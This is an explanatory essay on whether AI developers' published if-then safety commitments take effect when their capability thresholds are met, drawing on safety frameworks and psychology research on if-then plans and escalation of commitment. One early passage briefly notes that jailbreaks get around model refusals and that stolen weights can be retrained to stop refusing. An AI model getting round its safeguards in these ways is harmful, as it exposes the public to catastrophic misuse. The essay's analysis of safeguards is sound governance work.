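# Do AI developers' if-then safety commitments take effect when their conditions are met?

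## What a conditional safety commitment is and what it means for one to take effect

A conditional safety commitment, also called an if-then commitment, is an AI developer's published promise to take a stated protective action if one of its models, or its research programme as a whole, meets a stated condition. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made such promises since 2023, at first about dangers that their models did not yet pose. The promises are tested when a model meets the condition and the promised action takes time and money while competitors are close behind.

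The usual example is help with biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the idea's early development in 2023, described this example in detail in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His condition is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to have a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may also store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy or store the model until it can.

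Both protections are necessary because each guards against something the other doesn't. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, so developers also filter what users ask and what the model answers. Those filters run on the developer's systems, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing.

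In this example, the ability to coach a novice is the capability threshold, the level of model ability that forms the "if" of the commitment. Some commitments instead use a speed of AI-driven research as the threshold. The filters and the weight security are safeguards, the protective measures that form the "then". Safeguards can also include a delay in training or release. Developers publish their thresholds and responses in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. To measure a model against these thresholds, developers run evaluations, which range from quiz questions about biology to trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help.

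### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely patterned on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous ability but posed no significant risk of catastrophe yet. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to harden its security before training such a model, and not to deploy it until expert testers had tried and failed to get it to help with catastrophic misuse. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. If safeguards lagged behind capability, Anthropic would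 pause training or delay release. Anthropic called this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The template came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. It set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, before and after adding safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, the company could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

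Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defined them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company listed possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not match them to thresholds. It would choose safeguards case by case, so the commitment defines its conditions but leaves the response open.

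Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and from the start they allowed companies to change their approaches, provided they publicly explained why.

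Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The other eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026), although the promise required them only to write a document.

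### What the promises were for

If-then commitments are appealing because they don't require people to agree on when dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models within a few years and people who expect them much later or never cannot agree on whether to slow down now, but both can accept a rule that imposes delay only when a model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky thought the first group would expect important safeguards soon, while the second would expect to do little beyond the testing. He also saw the commitments as a prototype for regulation and as a planning tool, since a company that forecasts when its models will cross a threshold knows when it will need working filters. He conceded that nobody can fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks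 are huge and imminent.

Anthropic had four purposes of its own, which Anthropic (2026) set out in a review of how the policy had fared:

- an internal forcing function, making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models so that staff would build them faster;
- a "race to the top", in which rival companies would adopt similar policies and these might in time become industry standards or law;
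- more agreement about risk, with a crossed threshold serving as evidence that Anthropic could take to governments and other companies;
- preparation for later thresholds, whose safeguards no single company could supply, in the hope that governments would by then see the danger and help.

The forcing function works through the pause. Anthropic explained when it announced the policy that a company that must stop training until its safeguards are adequate has a direct commercial reason to build them. But much of what Anthropic hoped for could happen without any halt or delay. Competitors can copy a framework while every threshold is still far off, and engineers can build filters ahead of the deadline. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic developed its filters against weapons-related misuse to meet the ASL-3 standard,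 which it activated in May 2025. This is good evidence that the frameworks were useful, but much weaker evidence that a company would carry out an expensive response while a rival was close behind.

The people behind the idea did not expect voluntary promises to be enough on their own. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected them to be insufficient to contain the risks. Karnofsky warned against expecting them to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

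### Taking effect, and the ways of failing to

A commitment takes effect, or fires, when its condition occurs, the developer recognises it in time, and the developer carries out the promised response at the promised strength. It can fall short in five ways. A false alarm is a separate kind of error.

| Outcome | What happens in the biological-weapons example |
|---|---|
| Takes effect | The model can coach a novice; the developer finds this out before release and has both the filters and the weight security in place |
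| Missed | The model can coach a novice, and nobody at the company finds out or acknowledges it |
| Late | The developer discovers the ability after months of public use and only then adds safeguards |
| Partial | The filters go live, but weight security stays at the old standard |
| Waived | The developer accepts that the model has crossed the threshold and invokes an exception |
| Repealed | The developer deletes or loosens the promise before it has to act on it |
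| False alarm | Tests point to an ability that the model lacks, and the developer halts or adds safeguards needlessly |

Anthropic planned for some of these errors in its 2023 policy. If a test result crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model had in fact exceeded the next safety level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger warranted deleting them. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk. Such a late response still does some good, unlike a miss.

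Waivers rely on an escape clause, which lets a developer set its commitment aside in stated circumstances. METR recommended one for a developer that judges the risk from its rivals' continued progress unacceptably high and has exhausted every other way of preventing it. The developer could then continue if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's original exception was narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing ahead so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. A company that uses its escape clause technically complies with its framework, but the promised protection is still missing. A waiver is therefore a failure to take effect even when it is not a breach.

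Repeal is harder to see from outside, because once a company has amended the text, it can truthfully report full compliance with what remains. An amendment is a repeal if the same model would now trigger a weaker response than before, or none. Many amendments are harmless, and some strengthen a framework by replacing a bad test or making a vague threshold more precise.

A developer that sets its trigger lower will miss fewer dangerous models but halt needlessly more often, and METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science might not produce tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A false alarm delays the developer and reduces its revenue, while a miss exposes everyone else to harm, so a company that sets its own trigger has a reason to set it too high. In practice, nobody may learn which error has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that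 several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. This shows that the companies had safeguards ready and were willing to use them, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can tell when a model is dangerous.

Even when a commitment takes effect, how much it protects depends on what the developer promised. Meta promises to stop development at the top level of its scale. NVIDIA's promise for its top level is far easier to keep, because it requires staff to complete a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee to approve it.

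### Four links and the product rule

A commitment takes effect only if four requirements are met. Someone must recognise the condition in time, the response must be ready, the developer must be willing to carry it out despite its downsides, and the commitment must not have been weakened. The components METR recommended in 2023 closely match these requirements: limits and evaluations for recognition, protective measures for readiness, preparation for a pause for willingness, and accountability, which is meant to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

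Anthropic's first policy had a provision for each link. To recognise ASL-3 abilities in time, the company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level of real concern, so that a model just short of the trigger at one test could not reach that level before the next. It had already begun work on the ASL-3 security measures, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Any change to the policy needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board's members.

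The chance that all four links hold is a product in which each factor is the chance of one link given that the earlier ones have held. Given that a model has met the condition, and reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(takes effect) = P(recognised) × P(ready | recognised) × P(willing | recognised, ready) × P(rule intact | recognised, ready, willing)

If each of the four factors is 0.8, the commitment's chance of taking effect is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it fails more often than it works even though no factor is obviously weak. For that chance to reach 0.8, each factor would have to be about 0.95. The overall chance also cannot exceed the lowest factor. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is willing to accept what the commitment requires, even excellent tests cannot raise the overall chance above 30 per cent.

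The four chances are not independent, though, because they all depend on the same company, so multiplying separate estimates of them gives the wrong overall chance. A company that takes the danger seriously tends to pay for good tests and early work on safeguards, and to defend the rule. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, with a 0.95 chance at every link, and half are careless, with a 0.65 chance. The average at each link is still 0.8. But the careful half succeed about 81 per cent of the time and the careless half about 18 per cent, which averages roughly 50 per cent, rather than the 41 per cent that comes from multiplying four chances of 0.8. In the product rule, each factor is higher than the last, because every link that holds makes it more likely that the developer is a careful one.

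The cost of responding can also affect whether a company finds that a condition has been met. When Anthropic's policy came out, its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that a company which both releases models and tests them faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues review, has similarly argued that the high cost of a pause gives developers strong incentives to comply only superficially. A company that wants to avoid the response can look less hard for the condition, or rewrite the rule while the condition is still some way off. The thresholds it does declare crossed will then tend to be the ones that are easy to act on, so its record will overstate its willingness to act on the costly ones.

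Psychologists have run experiments on the if-then plans people make for themselves. The results mainly concern recognition (whether a person notices the moment to act) and readiness (whether they have a response prepared). Organisational researchers have studied managers who set a limit and then override it. That work concerns whether people are willing to accept the sacrifice a rule requires, and whether the rule is still in force when it is needed.

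## If-then plans in individuals and groups: how they work and when they fail

People often fail to do what they intend to do. A review of 422 studies by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, summarised in *Implementation intentions* (2015), found that the strength of people's intentions accounted on average for 28 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Psychologists count that as a large effect, but it leaves most of the variation to other causes. Only about half of the people who want to exercise do so, according to research reviewed in *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021).

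In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer suggested that a second kind of intention could help such people. A goal intention states what a person wants to achieve, such as an A in a psychology course. An implementation intention exists only to serve that goal, and states when and how the person will act on it: "If situation Y arises, then I will do Z." The student might plan that when they go to bed on Sunday night, they will set an early alarm and read the textbook before the lecture.

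Gollwitzer and his colleague Heinz Heckhausen had earlier divided the pursuit of a goal into four phases. A person weighs up wishes, decides on one and plans how to achieve it, acts, and finally judges the result. They called the decision "crossing the Rubicon", and implementation intentions come after it. In *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran conclude that people need reasons to pursue a goal before they have decided on it, and a method once they have.

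A conditional safety commitment has the same if-then form as an implementation intention. Whether a company can expect the same benefits from it depends on how implementation intentions work in people.

### How a plan works

In Gollwitzer's theory, each half of an if-then plan has its own effect, and the "if" half makes the situation it names easier to notice. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, describe an experiment in which Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden gave participants the goal of redeeming a coupon while walking through a cafeteria to the exit. The researchers told everyone what they would see on the way, and asked half of them to turn this information into an if-then plan. Before the walk, all the participants had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. The planners were faster at recognising words connected with the place where they were to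 act, and more of them redeemed the coupon. Their greater speed statistically accounted for the link between planning and redeeming.

This alertness doesn't seem to cause false alarms. Webb and Sheeran found that planners responded faster to the situation they had named, but were no more likely than other participants to respond to similar situations that did not call for action. Better detection also helps when an opportunity is brief. In a study by Dholakia and Bagozzi, 70 per cent of people with a plan acted within the time allowed, compared with 33 per cent of those with only a goal.

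An if-then plan links a situation to a response, so the response starts quickly and with little thought. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter showed people a video of someone defending discrimination against foreigners in Germany. All of them had the goal of arguing back, but those who also had an if-then plan began sooner, and their arguments were just as good. In another experiment, participants who had planned to press a button especially fast at the number 3 did so even while doing a difficult second task. The person thinks carefully once, in advance, and then acts almost by reflex, which Gollwitzer calls "strategic automaticity."

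Only the start of the planned action is automatic, though. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) point out in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* that the rest of the action may still require control and effort. For example, a plan can get a student to open a textbook, but reading it may still take effort.

### The screening experiment

In the best-known demonstration, Sheeran and Orbell (2000) sent questionnaires about cervical cancer screening to women registered at a medical practice in rural England, and 114 replied. The researchers asked half of these women, but not the other half, to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Three months after the screening invitations, 92 per cent of the planners had attended, against 69 per cent of the others, according to the practice's medical records.

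Out of 100 women without plans, 31 would miss their screening, compared with 8 out of 100 women with plans. Planning prevented about three-quarters of the missed screenings. The researchers measured attendance, which is a harder test than booking, and didn't rely on the women's own reports.

But both groups of women were highly motivated to be screened from the start, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, and only half of those who received the questionnaire returned it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a plan would do for a woman who dreads the procedure or cannot get to the clinic.

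A related experiment suggests that the plans worked by preventing forgetting. Orbell, Hodgkins and Sheeran studied breast self-examination and found that 64 per cent of the women with a plan examined themselves, compared with 14 per cent of those without one. Among the women without a plan who did not examine themselves, 70 per cent gave forgetting as the reason.

### How large the effect is

Researchers put results from different experiments on a common scale with the effect size d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

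d = (average with a plan − average without a plan) / standard deviation

A d of 0 means planning makes no difference, and a d of 1 means the average planner scores one standard deviation higher than the average person in the comparison group. Converting the screening result from percentages in the standard way gives a d of about 0.9.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), a meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on goal achievement. Most of those studies compared people who had a goal and a plan with people who had only the goal, as *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* notes, so the figure measures what a plan adds to a goal.

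The estimated average effect has since dropped. In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether a study measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. The Behavioral Scientist article gives an overall average of 0.36, with behaviour lowest at 0.27. It also reports two attempts to correct for unpublished studies, which gave 0.35 and 0.15.

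The table converts each figure into the share of the comparison group that the average planner would outperform, assuming scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If planning had no effect, the share would be 50 per cent.

| Estimate | d | Share outperformed by the average planner |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests, 2006 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
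| 642 tests, all outcomes, lower corrected figure | 0.15 | 56% |

Selective publication probably explains part of the fall. Small studies produce erratic results, and journals are more likely to print the impressive ones, so an early average tends to be too high. The larger analysis also covers thoughts and feelings, but that cannot explain the fall, because behaviour has the lowest average of the three. Of the two corrections for selective publication, trim-and-fill barely changed the average. It looks for a lopsided scatter among the small studies and adds the ones that seem to be missing. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many models of how a study's result affects its chance of publication, more than halved the estimate. Because the corrected averages differ so much, 0.15 is a plausible low figure but far from settled.

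Estimates of how well planning works also depend on how researchers measure behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites work by Presseau and colleagues on planning and health, in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. People who have just written a plan may well be reluctant to admit they ignored it.

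*The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) pooled 42 studies with 12,957 children and found a similar average effect of 0.31. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the methods before the results were known, so the researchers had little room to choose a favorable analysis.

Large trials outside the laboratory have found smaller effects. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, at what time, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among the people assigned to these calls and 42.9 per cent among those who received no call, a difference equivalent to a d of about 0.02. Many people did not answer the phone. Among those who did, the researchers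 estimated an effect of 4.1 percentage points, but that includes any effect the call would have had without the planning questions. Some trials find no effect. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports two randomised trials of planning combined with imagining the activity, neither of which increased exercise.

### When plans work and when they fail

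A plan helps only if the goal behind it is strong. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (2005), asked 85 British undergraduates how many hours they meant to study independently in the coming week, then had some of them write down where and when they would study each day. The plans helped students with strong intentions reach their targets but did not help those with weak ones. In a second experiment, the researchers activated a goal without the participants' awareness, and plans improved performance only when that goal was relevant to the task. Strength of intention also mattered in the breast self-examination study, where 64 per cent of all the women who made plans carried out the examination, but every one of those with a strong intention did.

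Multiplying the probabilities of the four links gives the same pattern. Suppose that planning raises both the chance of recognising the condition and the chance of having the response ready from 0.7 to 0.9, and that nobody weakens the rule. For a developer with a 0.9 chance of being willing to respond, the commitment's chance of taking effect rises from 0.44 to 0.73. For a developer with a 0.3 chance, it rises from 0.15 to 0.24, about a third of the more willing developer's gain.

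Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer analyzed 642 tests and found larger effects when plans had an explicit if-then format, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated. The if-then format adds a starting point to the plan. For example, "when I am about to decide, I will review the alternatives" recommends the same action as "I will review the alternatives" but also specifies when to start.

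A plan also needs to name a situation that the person will recognise. "If I have time, then I will study" does not, because the person must still decide whether they have time. A broad cue can still work. In a study by Epton and Armitage, which Bieleke and colleagues review, 133 British office workers planned how to stay physically active. Some linked their responses to as many as ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and others to a single general one, the temptation to be inactive. In self-reports two months later, both groups were more active, with no difference between them, while a group without plans was less active.

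An if-then plan goes unused if its situation never arises, and it may not carry over to a different situation. *Management in times of crisis* (Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer, 2020) describes a pricing game in which each player could earn more by undercutting a partner, but the two earned more in total if neither did. Some players planned to consider the joint payoff whenever they were about to set a price. They cooperated more with members of their own business alliance, but not with strangers or in a similar investment game for which they had no plan.

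Habits compete with if-then plans because both tie a situation to a response, habits through repetition and plans through a single decision. In a meta-analysis that Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer cite, Ouellette and Wood found that habits predicted behaviour better than intentions did for frequent acts in stable surroundings, while intentions were the better predictor for rare acts in changing surroundings. A plan for a rare event therefore has less habit to overcome, but whoever made it also gets little practice in carrying it out.

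For safety commitments, the most important condition is probably how much is lost by following the plan. In experiments reviewed by Bieleke and colleagues, Legrand and colleagues had 240 students match coloured cards on a screen as fast as possible. One correct card always appeared before the others, so choosing it was fastest. Some students had only the goal of speed, while others had an if-then plan for pressing the matching key. The researchers then attached a penalty to choosing the early card, using a different penalty in each of three experiments. The table gives the percentage of early cards that students chose in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

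| Penalty for choosing the early card | Goal only, first to last quarter | If-then plan, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of white noise | 73.6% to 60.2% | 72.4% to 70.0% |
| Having to press a key repeatedly | 73.4% to 63.4% | 73.8% to 76.6% |
| Losing money | 59.9% to 39.0% | 72.1% to 30.5% |

The students with plans tolerated the noise and the extra key presses better than the others. When the early card cost them money, they abandoned it, and their choices of it fell even further than those of the students without plans. Bieleke and colleagues regard this as good news, because it means a plan does not keep people in a pursuit that is no longer worthwhile. The same flexibility would be a failure in a safety commitment, because the people it protects want the developer to keep it even when the developer would be better off breaking it.

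### Plans to stop

Most of these experiments are about starting something. A developer that promises to pause must instead stop work it has already invested heavily in, and people are bad at stopping such work. Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action "escalation of commitment", and a few have tested whether if-then plans reduce it.

In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) gave 183 participants at the University of Hamburg what they presented as a general knowledge test. Each person chose one of three strategies and justified the choice in writing, which makes people cling to their choice. One group then began the test without further instruction. A second group adopted the goal of always using the best strategy. The other two groups adopted the same goal and also planned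 how to respond to disappointing feedback, one by switching strategy and the other by thinking about how the strategy had been going. During the test, everyone received false feedback that they were failing, after which they could change strategy.

When their scores had been getting worse before the bad news, both groups with plans gave up their strategy more often than the groups without plans. When their scores had been improving, only the people who had planned to switch still gave it up at a high rate. Those who had planned to reflect considered the recent improvement and more often kept their strategy. In an earlier pilot study, planners who switched were no more dissatisfied with their strategy than anyone else, but they acted on their dissatisfaction.

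In a second experiment, Henderson and colleagues put people under time pressure, which strengthened the effect of the plan to switch but not that of the plan to reflect. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of plan. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if safeguards lagged behind was a plan to switch. Google DeepMind's decision to choose safeguards case by case, and NVIDIA's requirement of a risk assessment and a committee's approval, are closer to plans to reflect. A review makes it easier for a company to act on what it has just learned and avoids some needless halts. But if the laboratory result holds for companies, a review is weaker protection than a pledge to pause when a rival's launch is near and recent results look encouraging.

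Still, a plan to think can help. Doerflinger and colleagues asked 83 participants to act as a company's chief financial officer and invest €10 million in one of two divisions. After good or bad news about that division, each participant had to split another €8 million between the two. Some had planned in advance to deliberate thoroughly if the situation looked unfavourable. This plan made them less inclined to stick with a failing division. It had the same effect in two further experiments with a card game based on poker, in which players' decisions had real consequences for them.

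### Groups that plan together

Companies act through groups, which have their own difficulties. Wieber, Thuermer and Gollwitzer (2012) describe groups that fail to act even though they are committed to a goal, know what to do and are able to do it. The same researchers have tested collective plans, in which the group agrees that "if we are in situation Y, then we will do Z".

The two experiments by Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer that most resemble a safety commitment involve a fictional kindergarten. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (2015), students in groups of three acted as a city council committee and decided three times how much of its budget to spend on the building. They received only good news at first, then a mixture, and finally mostly bad news, including oil contamination in the sandbox. Each time, they learned that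 continuing as planned would take at least half of the available money.

All 39 groups in the first experiment set out to make the best decisions and to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier choices. The only difference was that 18 groups also made an if-then plan to judge the project this way at the moment of decision. In the first round, the groups with and without a plan invested similar shares of the budget. In the second and third, the groups with a plan acted on their goal and cut their spending, while the others kept theirs high.

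The second experiment, with 46 groups, gave a weaker result. The researchers told the students that spending less would merely slow the project down. Groups with a plan kept their investment steady as the news worsened, while groups with only a goal or with neither increased theirs. In the last round, the groups with a plan invested less than those with neither (p = .039, where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the plan made no difference). They also invested less than the groups with only a goal, but that gap was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .081).

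Every group in both experiments invested at least half of the available money. The plans limited spending to roughly what the project needed, and no committee cancelled the kindergarten. Wieber and colleagues think this was sensible, since nothing in the scenario showed that the project was bound to fail. The experiments support the idea that a plan can make a group more cautious, but because no group stopped, they provide little evidence about whether a plan can make one stop.

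Another result from Thürmer and colleagues bears on recognition. They gave each member of a three-person team different information, so that the team could find the best option only by pooling what its members knew. The teams had six minutes for each decision and 45 pieces of information to discuss. Those that planned, in if-then form, to reconsider rejected options just before writing down their choice solved 12 per cent of the problems. Teams given the same advice without the if-then wording solved none. In an AI company, the people who test a model, guard its weights and sell it may also each know something that the others don't.

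### What carries over to a company

The analogy is strongest where a company would otherwise forget, get distracted or hesitate. Staff working towards a launch can overlook a test, and engineers can put off building a filter that nobody needs yet. Anthropic's 2023 promise to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute is close to a textbook implementation intention, because staff can calculate when a test is due and know what to do. A company can also copy the "then" half of an individual's plan by building its filters in advance and naming the person who will switch them on.

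Group experiments strengthen this case because they show that if-then plans can work in groups as well as in individuals. The planning exercises took only about five minutes, and in one preliminary study they improved team decisions about as much as giving the team a leader who reminded members of their goals and rewards. The pricing game suggests that a plan can also lead people to give up some of their own money for a group. Thürmer and colleagues concluded that management teams should use such plans in a crisis, although their experiments tested students, not managers.

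The most serious objection is that plans help people do what they already want to do, and a company's motives are mixed. Its leaders may want to prevent a catastrophe and also want to release the model before a competitor does. In the screening study, the women had little to gain by missing the appointment. A developer that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its position in the market, so it is more like the students who lost money by sticking to their plan. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020) acknowledge in *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* that costly cooperation, as in the pricing game, makes sense only when others cooperate as well. Rival developers are more like the strangers in that game than like members of one alliance.

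A person with an if-then plan begins the planned response before second thoughts can interfere. A company's response has to pass through test reports, meetings and an executive's approval, and somebody can reconsider at each step. Preparing procedures in advance removes some of those steps, but the people in charge can still halt the procedure. A company therefore gets much of a plan's benefit in recognizing that the condition has been met, but only part of its benefit in acting on it.

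AI developers also face much harder conditions than participants in the experiments did. Experimenters made sure that the cue appeared and was unmistakable, whereas the evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold is often ambiguous. The screening study followed women for three months and the office-worker study lasted two, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards twenty months after publishing the policy that called for them. Sheeran and Orbell found that the longer people had to wait for a chance to act, the less often they carried out their intentions. In twenty months, a company can also replace the people who made the plan, leaving it to successors who took no part in the decision.

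Keller and colleagues report that people who have made a decision and are planning how to carry it out become less open to information that might call the decision into question. In one experiment, participants pumped up a simulated balloon that gained value with each pump but became worthless if it burst. Those who had just been planning a project of their own pumped longer than those who had been weighing an undecided question. A developer training a model is in a similar position to the planners, and warning signs are likely to appear during training.

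These experiments may underestimate safety commitments in one respect, though. Nobody else relies on a student's plan to study or complains when the student drops it. But a developer publishes its promise, and can lose the trust of its employees, customers and governments by breaking it. That risk can supply some of the motive that a private plan lacks. How much depends on whether outsiders can tell that the condition has been met and can penalize the company for ignoring it.

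## Stopping rules inside organisations: why managers override limits they set themselves

A promise to halt work if a stated condition is met is a stopping rule. Researchers have tested such rules on business decisions more ordinary than releasing an AI model. Managers need stopping rules because they find it hard to stop a failing project they have already committed to, a tendency called escalation of commitment.

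### Throwing good money after bad

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the standard demonstration in 1976. He asked 240 business students at the University of Illinois to play the financial vice-president of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development. They then read that five years later the division they chose was doing either better or worse, and they divided another $20 million between the two. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

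Students who had picked the division themselves and then received bad news gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. The division's need for money doesn't explain the difference, because students who had inherited the decision saw the same bad figures and spent less. Staw concluded that the students who had made the original choice were justifying themselves. Cutting the division off would have meant admitting a mistake, while further spending might still prove them right.

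*The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) describes a 2012 meta-analysis of the causes of escalation by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles. The meta-analysis found that people responsible for a project were more likely to persist with it, and that self-justification was a powerful cause. It also found no difference between undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals, which makes it more reasonable to apply the student experiments to managers. Several researchers have also found that people become keener to continue as a project nears completion, and Conlon and Garland saw this even in people who had not started the project. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late in training would face both pressures.

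In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2017), Boulding, Guha and Staelin described the effect of earlier involvement as robust. Later replications have been less consistent. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2021 attempt to repeat Staw's experiment and a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Escalation probably happens, but Staw's $13 million is a poor guide to how large the effect of responsibility is.

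The cause is also in dispute. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave managers a product-launch decision and varied how involved the manager was in the launch, how promising the product had looked beforehand, and how badly it then sold. Managers who had started out optimistic gave the bad news too little weight and persisted with a failing product, even when they had not made the original decision. If that is right, a company cannot solve the problem just by passing the decision to a colleague, since the colleague may have been optimistic about the product too.

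### Do stopping rules work?

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of making people respond to bad news. Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe its six techniques in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. Three of them reduced spending on the failing option: asking people to set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they reached their decision. Asking people to list each option's advantages and disadvantages did not help, and telling them that others would judge the results of their original investment made matters worse.

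The results on accountability now look doubtful. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce them in 2021, despite copying the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. Their replication did not test the minimum targets.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways to reduce senior executives' bias towards continuing with a failing new product. Two gave the executives better information, by stressing the uncertainties and bad outcomes or by pointing out other uses for the money. Neither greatly reduced the bias. Asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little. Committing them at launch to a rule that someone else had already set worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision. The newcomers were marginally less inclined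 to continue than the executives committed to a preset rule, but none of the five methods removed the bias completely.

This is bad news for AI developers, who write their own rules. It also seems to conflict with Simonson and Staw's finding that self-set targets help. The results may differ because Simonson and Staw measured how much money people put in, while Boulding, Morgan and Staelin measured whether people stopped. A self-set target may make people spend more carefully without making them quit, as when the committees planning a kindergarten cut its budget but still built it.

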